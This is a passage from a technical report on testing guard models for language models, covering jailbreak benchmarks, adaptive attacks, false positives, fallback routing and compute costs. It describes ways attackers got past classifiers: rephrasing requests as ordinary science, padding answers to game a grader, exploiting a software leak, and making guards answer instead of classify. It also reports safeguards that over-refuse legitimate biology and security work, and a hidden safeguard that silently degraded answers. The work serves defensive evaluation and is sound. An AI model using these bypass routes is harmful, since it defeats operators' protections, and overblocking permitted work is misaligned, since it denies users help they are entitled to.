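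Zizzo and colleagues offer two readings of their results. Either public datasets cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough that a small classifier is sufficient, or large guard models are better at detecting unfamiliar attacks and the public data is too narrow to show it. The second reading is at least plausible, because two of the "new" datasets collect role-playing jailbreaks of the same kind as one of the training datasets. The small classifiers were therefore trained on many similar prompts, though not on the same ones.

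### Newer guard models on public test sets

More recent comparisons cover current models but contain fewer real attacks. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares fifteen models, including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian 4.1. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the fifteen models, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It publishes the prompt or policy it gave each model, so outsiders can check the setup.

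Each model classified 7,232 requests from three public datasets: WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The main score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so each of XSTest's 450 prompts has about eleven times the weight of each of ToxicChat's 5,083. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts, so it tests overblocking as much as detection. The setup doesn't include a model for the guard to protect or an attacker who reacts to the guard.

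The test was also harder for some models than for others. Qwen3Guard and the Llama Guard models used their own built-in formats, while gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma had to apply a broad policy that Artificial Analysis wrote. For ShieldGemma, the policy covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google designed it for. A low score for any of these three models may mean the policy suits it badly. Several developers have trained their guard models on the data released with WildGuard, which probably gives those models an advantage on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project.

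The largest of the newer comparisons, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested fourteen models on 79,331 samples from four public collections. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, ahead of both the 12B Llama Guard and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard. Its recall was 84%, so it still missed about one harmful sample in six. Much of this material is openly hateful, violent or threatening, so recall on disguised requests could easily be lower.

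### Prompts that nobody has published

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful aim as a business or research task and avoid openly harmful words. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, for example, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

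These figures aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 31-point drop unrelated to novelty. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts together, so we can estimate how many each model caught in each group. The estimates below are ranges because Young doesn't report results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

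| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did perform much worse on the new prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.3 performed somewhat worse. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, and its accuracy was higher on the public prompts only because it correctly allowed the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.2, which Young singles out for generalising best, also shows no clear change, but this consistency is of little use because it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both groups.

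Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the evidence can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as an unfamiliar style. Another possibility is that the study's definition of harmful differs from the guard models'. In one of the new prompts, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A con artist might ask this, but so might a real vendor, and many moderation policies would allow it. Young's annotators nearly always agreed on the labels, but they could still have been applying a stricter policy than the one the guard model learned.

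The sample is also small, at 145 prompts. All are single English messages, and Young wrote them expecting them to be difficult. The results show that a guard model with 90% recall on public jailbreaks can miss most prompts of another kind, but they don't show how often real attackers use that kind.

Young also reports that smaller models did better than larger ones from the same family. For Llama Guard 3, this is mostly because the smaller model flags more prompts of every kind. The 1B version caught 58% of the harmful prompts, compared with 22% for the 8B version, but it also flagged 36% of the harmless ones, compared with 3%. Sharma and colleagues instead found that, at a fixed false positive rate, larger classifiers were more robust and larger input classifiers also lost less recall on unfamiliar attacks.

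Two of the ten models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of its replies and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%, and some of those replies contained the harmful material requested. Wang and colleagues did not see this when they tried 203 prompt injections on their guard models, which always classified the prompt, though sometimes wrongly. Users of a real product would normally never see the guard model's output. But if the software lets a request through when it finds no verdict, an attacker can get past the guard model by making it reply without one.

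### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Once a set of jailbreaks is public, developers can train a guard model on it or on examples modelled on it. Testing the model on that set then measures how well it detects kinds of attack it was trained on. Removing exact duplicates from the training data doesn't solve this, because many jailbreaks are variations on a few templates.

A fixed prompt also doesn't change after it is blocked. *aiXamine* (2026), which tests chat models and not separate guards, scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to two collections of standard jailbreaks and to an adaptive attack in which another language model keeps rewriting its prompt. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on each standard collection but 20 on the adaptive attack. Grok 4 scored 97 and nearly 100 on the standard collections but 23 on the adaptive attack. Claude 4.5 dropped only to 96. The standard collections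 didn't reveal this difference because all three models scored high on them.

Attackers can also try again, while a test usually reports the average over single attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra helped with chemical weapons in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 76%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions may never get an answer and a person who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 tries. The calculation mainly shows why a low average success rate doesn't make a model safe from someone persistent.

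However, one successful jailbreak may not help an attacker much if they need a long series of answers. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

### People who adapt to the guard

Sharma and colleagues paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, to find out whether one was possible. They received 800 applications through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security testers, and invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 participated actively. The researchers estimate from usage logs and surveys that the testers worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's more cautious phrase, "over 3,000 hours", is based on this estimate.

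The testers had to get the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons using a single jailbreak strategy. A report could earn up to $15,000. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an unrestricted one. The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker without the relevant expertise would not get that feedback.

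None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained more than six answers at half the detail of the unrestricted model, and none contained more than five at full detail. When the researchers combined all of each person's reports, nobody had more than six answers at full detail. One report at first appeared to succeed completely because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

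The questions varied widely in difficulty. At half detail, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four contained an answer to the hardest. A test with ten easy questions might well have produced a "universal" jailbreak, so the choice of questions matters almost as much as the choice of attacks.

The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked like ordinary science, and others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points for technical detail whether or not they were useful. None of the successful reports used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful purpose in plain view. These results are encouraging for the classifiers, but the scores partly measure how good people were at getting points from an automatic grader.

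The biggest reservation is that the threshold was too strict for a public product. This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The programme therefore showed that a very strict pair of classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attacks by skilled people, but not that a usable pair could.

The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts to see how much each part of the system reduced successful attacks. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with the usual built-in safety. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low because testers had softened many questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful enough to count.

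The later, deployable version had a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons, and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks rather than human attackers. They built these by combining known techniques, new ones from their own testing, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. The main test used 5,681 attempts built from techniques they hadn't used to vary the training data, including some designed specifically to get around classifiers.

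With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. An attack needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer to count as successful, whereas the bounty programme required half the points, so this test was stricter on the defence in that respect.

This is strong evidence that the classifiers learned more than a list of known tricks. However, the test was fixed and written by the team that built the defence. The researchers also set the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own jailbreak collection, which appears to have included the held-out attempts. Adjusting two thresholds on thousands of prompts leaves little room for overfitting, but an independent set would have been better. The two results also can't be combined, because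 people tested the version that refused too much, while the automated test used the version that could be deployed.

More recent searches for universal jailbreaks test the complete safeguards of commercial systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. FAR.AI found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking each of the two weaker systems cost less than $300. These results don't measure how much of the protection comes from guard models and how much from built-in safety. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the result gives only a minimum for what an attacker would have to spend.

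### A test procedure

An operator can't repeat a bounty programme with hundreds of people for every guard model it considers, but a smaller test can cover the weaknesses that published scores tend to miss.

1. Fix the setup before looking at any attack results. Use the exact prompt format that the developer documents, since Young found that changing the format moved one model's accuracy from 49% to 69%. Set the threshold on harmless requests, at a false positive rate the product can live with, and decide what the software does when the guard model returns no verdict.

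2. Hold out whole sources, not random prompts. If half of a jailbreak collection helps to choose or train the guard model, the other half is no longer a fair test. Write some new prompts as well, in the product's own subject area, and have at least two people label them under the policy that the product will actually use. For each harmful prompt, add a harmless one in the same style, so that the guard model can't do well by flagging everything that sounds like business or research.

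3. Check that the attacks work. Run each one on a model without safeguards and discard those that produce nothing harmful. Then run the rest on the real guarded model twice, with the guard and without it, and record both the pass rate and the attack success rate. If only the attack success rate is low, as with the Bengali requests above, the protection comes from the guarded model and may vanish when someone replaces that model.

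4. Put the same requests into every language that users are likely to write in, including languages the guard model doesn't officially support. Using different requests for each language would mix up two effects. Have a fluent speaker check the translations and a sample of the answers, because an automatic grader may misjudge them too.

5. Test complete conversations. Include some that move towards a harmful request gradually and some that spread it over several messages, and give the guard model exactly as much of the history as it will receive in the product. Count a conversation as one attempt, which succeeds if harmful content gets through at any point. Long harmless conversations belong in the test as well.

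6. Let people attack the finished system, at the thresholds that will be used in production. Tell them how it works, show them what it blocks, and give them enough time to change their approach. Give them a fixed list of questions that a real attacker would need answered, and record how many each strategy unlocks and how long it took to find. Automated adaptive attacks are a cheap addition, particularly multi-turn ones, but the people in Anthropic's programme found weaknesses in the grading and the software that a script aimed at the classifier might have missed.

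7. Report every type of attack and every language on its own line, with the number of attempts. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. To be reasonably sure that it is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

Any attack that gets past the guard model is useful training data, but developers can't test with it again once they have trained on it. They should test the retrained model on new prompts, preferably from people who didn't write the first set, and keep some of those prompts private for the next round.

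## Keeping harmless requests from being blocked

Nearly everything people send to a chatbot is harmless, so even an accurate guard model can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and the guard model catches 90 of them, a recall of 90%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. If that rate is 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and its precision is about 15%.

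Even if the guard model caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision at the 1% false positive rate would still be only 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. When harm is this rare, the threshold should therefore be based on how many false alarms are acceptable in the product. The example assumes 90% recall at both rates, but lowering a single guard model's false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would lose some recall.

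The number of flags limits what the operator can do with them. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, 590 flags take about 20 hours and 10,089 take about 336 hours. In both cases, precision is too low to justify closing someone's account over a single flag.

If false alarms were random, a user who sends 50 harmless requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% rate, and a 2.5% chance at the 0.05% rate. In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people whose work is close to a forbidden topic. A microbiologist may have harmless requests blocked throughout the day while most users never notice the guard model, and this difference can't be seen from the average rate.

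### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Wang and colleagues measured false positive rates on two sets of harmless prompts. The first was 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. The second was 1,000 prompts drawn at random from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't.

GradientCuff, the gradient-based method that had resisted X-Teaming better than any other defence, flagged the most AlpacaEval prompts, at 8.3%. On OR-Bench, the highest rate was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend that prompts a second language model to look for harmful parts of a request. Another version, which first summarises what the user wants, flagged considerably fewer. WildGuard flagged over 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when given only the request, but under 5% when also given the answer. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner also flagged fewer prompts when given the answer.

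Seeing the model's answer helps a classifier because many requests have both a harmless and a harmful reading. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together may want to avoid an accident or cause one. If the guarded model replies with a list of safety warnings, the exchange is harmless whatever the user intended. An input classifier sees only the request, so it has to predict what the answer will contain, and a cautious one tends to block requests that would have received harmless answers.

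Part of the drop in false positives may not help users. If the guarded model refuses a harmless request, a guard model that reads the refusal should find nothing to flag, so the false positive rate goes down even though the user got no help. Operators should therefore also count the guarded model's own refusals of harmless requests.

WildGuard was only slightly less protective when it checked the answer. The average success rate of the nine attacks was 15.8%, compared with 14.3% when it checked only requests. But checking the answer adds a delay because the answer has to be generated first, so an operator who can't accept that delay may prefer to check only requests and tolerate more false alarms.

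### Why test sets and real traffic disagree

Every prompt in OR-Bench resembles a harmful one, while most real requests are about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans. If a guard model flags 10% of suspicious-looking harmless requests and 0.02% of other harmless ones, its false positive rate would be 0.07% in a general chatbot where one request in 200 looks suspicious. The same model at the same threshold would have a rate of 3% in a product for toxicologists where 30% of requests look suspicious.

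This is a large part of why the rates on OR-Bench are so much higher than the production refusal rates of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were 0.38% in the first paper and 0.05% in 2026. Those classifiers also look for a much narrower range of harm than WildGuard does. Some of the "false positives" on OR-Bench may reflect a stricter policy rather than a mistake.

Public over-refusal sets are good for comparing guard models and for finding the words that make them block harmless requests, but they can't be used to predict how many of a product's users will be blocked.

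### Blocked tasks and worse answers

A safeguard can make a product less useful by blocking harmless tasks or by lowering the quality of the answers that users do receive. A separate guard model shouldn't lower answer quality, because the guarded model receives the same text and has the same parameters as before. Safety training changes the parameters that produce every answer, so it can affect quality, as can defences that rewrite the request and the character-swapping method that Wang and colleagues tested.

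The best-known evidence comes from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had extra classifiers, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where the classifiers didn't trigger. Where they did, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handled flagged requests.

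The company ran these tests itself, and "broadly comparable" scores don't rule out a small difference. But the design should lead to this result, and only a surprising fault in the surrounding software would lead to a different one.

Operators can easily confuse the two effects when they run a benchmark with the guard model switched on. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the guard model blocks 5% of the questions at random, the score falls to 76%, even though the answers to the remaining questions haven't changed. If blocked questions are reported separately, operators can see whether to adjust the guard model or look for a fault elsewhere.

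### Setting the threshold on live traffic

The most reliable way to choose a threshold is to run the guard model on real traffic for a while in shadow mode, where it scores every exchange but blocks nothing. The operator can then use the recorded scores to work out what any threshold would have blocked.

Setting a threshold that blocks very few harmless requests takes a lot of data. A thousand harmless requests are enough to set a rough threshold that blocks 1% of them, but at 0.05%, an average of only half a request would score above the threshold. With 100,000 requests, about 50 should score above it, though chance could easily make the count 36 or 64.

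The operator doesn't have to label all these requests. In the example at the start of this section, the guard model with a 1% false positive rate flags 1.009% of all traffic, so the share of flagged traffic is nearly the same as the false positive rate. With a 0.05% false positive rate, it flags 0.059%, and about one flag in seven is correct. At that rate, people need to read the flagged exchanges, or a random sample of them, to separate the correct flags from the false alarms.

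Reviewers should pay most attention to the exchanges that score between two possible thresholds. If the lower threshold adds 2,000 flags and reviewers find four harmful exchanges among them, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. That may be worth it to stop help with a biological weapon, but hardly to stop insults. Reviewers should also sort false alarms by topic, language and customer, because the overall rate can be tolerable even when some users are blocked too often to work.

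Shadow mode can't measure recall. In the example, the guard model misses ten harmful exchanges, which at the 1% rate are among nearly 990,000 unflagged ones. Recall has to be measured with jailbreak tests.

Once the threshold looks acceptable, the operator can let the guard model block requests in a small share of live traffic and compare the rates of complaints, repeated requests and abandoned conversations with those in the remaining traffic. This test reveals how users change their behaviour when they are blocked, which cannot be seen in recorded traffic. The operator should repeat the process whenever the guard model changes or the product attracts a new kind of user.

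Keeping conversations for review reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days. One reason it gives is to find and reduce false positives. The company says it logs all human access to the data and doesn't use it for training.

Shadow mode also leaves the product without the guard model's protection during the trial. That is fine when a company adds a guard model to a chatbot that has run safely for a year, but not when a new model could help with serious crimes. The alternative is to start with a strict threshold and loosen it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

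### What happens after a flag

The software usually refuses a flagged request. It can instead warn the user and let them rephrase or confirm the request, which suits minor harms but won't stop a determined attacker. A person can review the exchange, but usually too late to help the waiting user. The software can also pass the request to a weaker model, which was Anthropic's main choice for Fable 5.

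When the classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), Anthropic's apps sent it to Opus 4.8 and showed the user a notice. In the programming interface, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned the category of the refusal, but developers could choose to have another model answer automatically. According to Anthropic's help pages, app users can turn off the switch to another model, in which case a flag pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message. Anthropic bills some requests even if it blocks them before any answer appears, to make repeated attacks on the classifiers more expensive, so a false alarm can cost the user money.

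Falling back to a weaker model makes each false alarm less harmful, so the operator can set a stricter threshold. But this is safe only if the weaker model can't do much damage with the flagged requests. It also does little for users who pay for the stronger model because the weaker one can't do the job.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' thresholds so cautiously that they block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only material in this margin, not the dangerous material. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model because Anthropic wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers.

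Anthropic reported flags in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't comparable with the rates above. If every session had 20 requests and flags were random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 5% figure also includes correct flags, and it is an average over all users, many of whom never mention biology or security.

### Complaints from security and biology researchers

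Security researchers objected almost immediately. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, told TechCrunch in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that a request for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback, and that the classifiers seemed to react to keywords. Another source in the same article, from an AI security startup, thought it better to start strict and relax the rules over time. An open letter from researchers, reported by CyberScoop, called the guardrails notoriously oversensitive and said they blocked basic defensive work.

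Some false alarms had no obvious connection to security or biology. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report about a session where the user had typed only "hello!". It also quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the word "cancer" counted as a biosecurity risk.

A later study supports Unutmaz's complaint. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, sent Fable 5 health questions of the kind ordinary people ask. The terms most associated with a fallback were "survive" (95%), "cancer" (90%) and "cured" (87%). Another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 218 of the 243 questions that triggered a fallback. Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that the fallbacks followed disease vocabulary and how a question was framed, not unsafe intent. A classifier that blocks nearly a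 whole subject would be likely to produce this pattern, and an average over all sessions would barely show it.

Anthropic had expected complaints and promised to reduce false positives, but its next change made them more likely in security work. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Luta Security welcomed the return in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, but complained that defensive work still triggered the guardrails.

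Delay can be the main harm when a model refuses a security team's legitimate request. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, and switching to a downloadable model slowed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for the security group Cisco Talos, advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready. This advice is just as useful for any business that builds on a model whose guard it doesn't control.

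Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can teach the classifier to distinguish a question about lab results from one about making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost.

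Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Better classifiers may not fix this, because a vaccine developer and a weapons programme can send exactly the same request, and a classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. The operator needs to know who is asking, so Anthropic verifies professionals and gives them looser safeguards, through separate programmes for security and the life sciences.

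### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 originally had a fourth category of safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic didn't mention it in the launch announcement. According to the original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), the safeguard would be invisible to users. It would leave them on Fable 5 but make the model less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

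Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also work on people who ignored the terms.

There is a reasonable security argument for hiding such a safeguard, because some automated attacks change a prompt repeatedly and use each visible flag to locate the classifier's boundary. Attackers learn much less from a slightly worse answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this argument but asks why, if silence works so well, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

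Its main objection is that users can't report false positives they can't see, so the developer doesn't learn about them and has less incentive to fix them. The safeguard could also become broader without anyone outside noticing. Many AI safety researchers do work that resembles frontier development, and some became reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether the safeguard would affect them.

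The 0.03% figure understates the strength of this objection. An ordinary guard model doesn't change the answers it allows, and users know when it has intervened. With the hidden safeguard, anyone working near the restricted area had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, which made many unaltered answers less valuable too.

Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, according to a company statement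 that Willison (2026) quotes. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader wrote that the work was so good that they only knew about the switch from the notice. The fallback worked well, but without the notice this reader would not have known there was a false alarm to report.

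## Working out the memory, computation and delay

Besides blocking some harmless requests, a guard model takes up GPU memory, uses computation and can make users wait. An operator has to work out memory, computation and delay separately, because a guard can fill a whole GPU without adding any delay, or add many seconds of delay while using almost no extra memory.

### The memory sum

The memory a model needs is

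memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + working space

The first part is the memory for the weights, also called parameters. Most models use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so the weights of an 8B guard model take about 16 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same weights take about 4 GB.

An 8B guard doubles the memory needed for weights if the guarded model has the same size and precision. A 70B guarded model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so an 8B guard at 16 bits adds about 11%.

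The memory calculation includes every parameter, even when the model uses only some of them for each token. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard uses 3.6B of its 21B parameters per token, but it may use different ones for the next token, so the GPU has to hold all 21B.

The second part, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. For every token it reads, each layer of the model computes keys and values, lists of numbers that the model consults when it processes later tokens. Storing them saves the model from reading the text again. Each token takes up

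2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 8B, the base of several guard models, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 16 bits, a token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB), and sixteen such conversations at once take more memory than the weights.

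Other designs need less memory. In the 0.8B guard model *HaloGuard 2.0*, 18 of the 24 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text, and only the other six store more data as the text gets longer.

The total also depends on how long the software keeps each cache. If a guard gives a single verdict, the software can free the cache as soon as the guard produces it. A streaming guard needs its cache until the guarded model finishes its output, because the score for each new token depends on all the text before it. The average number of caches in memory is the number of requests per second multiplied by the average number of seconds each cache stays there.

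Suppose ten requests arrive every second, and each exchange reaches 2,048 tokens, which takes 0.25 GiB of cache in a guard built on Llama 3 8B. If a single-verdict guard takes 0.1 seconds per exchange, it holds one cache on average. A streaming guard that follows answers lasting 20 seconds holds 200 caches on average. These could take up to 50 GiB, over three times as much as the guard's weights.

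The third part, working space, holds temporary results during the calculation. Its size depends on the software and on how many tokens the GPU processes at once, so operators usually have to measure it.

### Measured footprints

Zizzo and colleagues recorded the memory use and speed of the defences in their benchmark, mostly on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Memory ranged from 91 MB, for a detector that compares prompts with known jailbreaks, to 26.03 GB, for the 13B chat model Vicuna. The table shows the average time for one prompt.

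| Defence | Memory | Processor | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known jailbreaks | 0.091 GB | GPU | 0.012 s |
| Comparison with known jailbreaks | 0.091 GB | CPU, 10 cores | 0.110 s |
| Random forest | 0.418 GB | CPU, 10 cores | 0.014 s |
| DeBERTa | 0.371 GB | GPU | 0.019 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 16.07 GB | GPU | 0.141 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 16.34 GB | GPU | 0.950 s |
| Vicuna, answering yes or no | 26.03 GB | GPU | 0.491 s |
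| Vicuna, writing a full answer | 26.03 GB | GPU | 5.567 s |
| Random character swaps | 13.48 GB | GPU | 17.979 s |

The formula predicts the larger figures well. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters take 16 GB and 13 billion take 26 GB. The match is so close that the measurements probably include very little KV cache. A guard that handles many long texts at once would therefore need more memory.

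Memory use does not reliably predict speed, however. Granite Guardian took almost seven times as long as Llama Guard 2, although the two are nearly the same size. Vicuna took eleven times as long to write a full answer as to answer yes or no, although it used the same memory for both. The character-swapping method was the slowest because it makes the language model answer several altered copies of each prompt.

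Wang and colleagues measured the memory overhead (the increase in peak GPU memory) and extra delay (the increase in average response time) from adding each defence to a system that already has a guarded model. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, had the largest memory overhead. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, had almost none. GradientCuff and the character-swapping method also needed almost no extra memory, because they use the guarded model itself for checking, but GradientCuff was still among the slowest defences.

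Their published ranking scores each defence's memory use from 0 (the most) to 1 (the least). GuardReasoner scores 0, WildGuard 0.41, Llama Guard about 0.7 and Prompt Guard 1. The scores are normalized, so they show only where each defence lies between the heaviest and the lightest, not how many gigabytes it uses. Because Prompt Guard added almost no memory, Llama Guard's score means it added roughly 30% as much as GuardReasoner.

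That gap is surprisingly large, because this Llama Guard has 7B parameters and even the largest GuardReasoner has only 8B. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also lists a high figure for GuardReasoner, up to 78 GB on an H100 (which usually has 80 GB), although the weights of an 8B model take only 16 GB. Popular software for running language models reserves most of a GPU's memory for KV caches as soon as it starts, so both results may reflect a software setting more than what GuardReasoner needs. To compare guards fairly, an operator should limit that reservation to the same size for each one, then record peak memory use with the longest texts and heaviest load that the product will handle.

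### Computation

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses and each token it processes. The compute overhead is therefore roughly

(guard's parameters in use × tokens it processes) / (guarded model's parameters in use × tokens it processes)

Suppose a 70B model reads a request of 500 tokens and writes an answer of 500. An 8B exchange classifier reads the same 1,000 tokens plus a policy of 500. Its overhead is (8 × 1,500) / (70 × 1,000), or 17%. If the software keeps the KV cache for the policy, which is the same every time, the guard processes only 1,000 tokens per exchange and the overhead falls to 11%. Beside an 8B guarded model, the same two figures would be 150% and 100%. (The first Constitutional Classifiers had a compute overhead of 23.7%.)

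A model that uses few of its parameters at a time can need a lot of memory but little computation. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the guard that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents to block harmful requests and requests outside an agent's job. One model they tried uses about 3B of its 30B parameters per token. Its median delay was 95 milliseconds (ms), compared with 170 ms for an ordinary 8B model, although its weights take almost four times as much memory at the same precision.

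A guard that checks an answer repeatedly can also waste computation by rereading it. For a 160-token answer checked every ten tokens, a guard that starts afresh each time reads 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 answer tokens, plus the request 16 times. A guard that keeps its KV cache reads the request and the 160 answer tokens only once. That is less than an eighth as many answer tokens, but the guard has to hold the cache in memory until the answer ends.

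Guards can save some computation by stopping harmful answers early. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4B guard that checks after each sentence or part of one. On harmful answers from WildGuardTest, stopping early saved an average of 451 tokens per answer. But these savings are unlikely to offset the computation the guard uses, because nearly all real traffic is harmless and the guard has to read that too.

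### When an input check adds no waiting time

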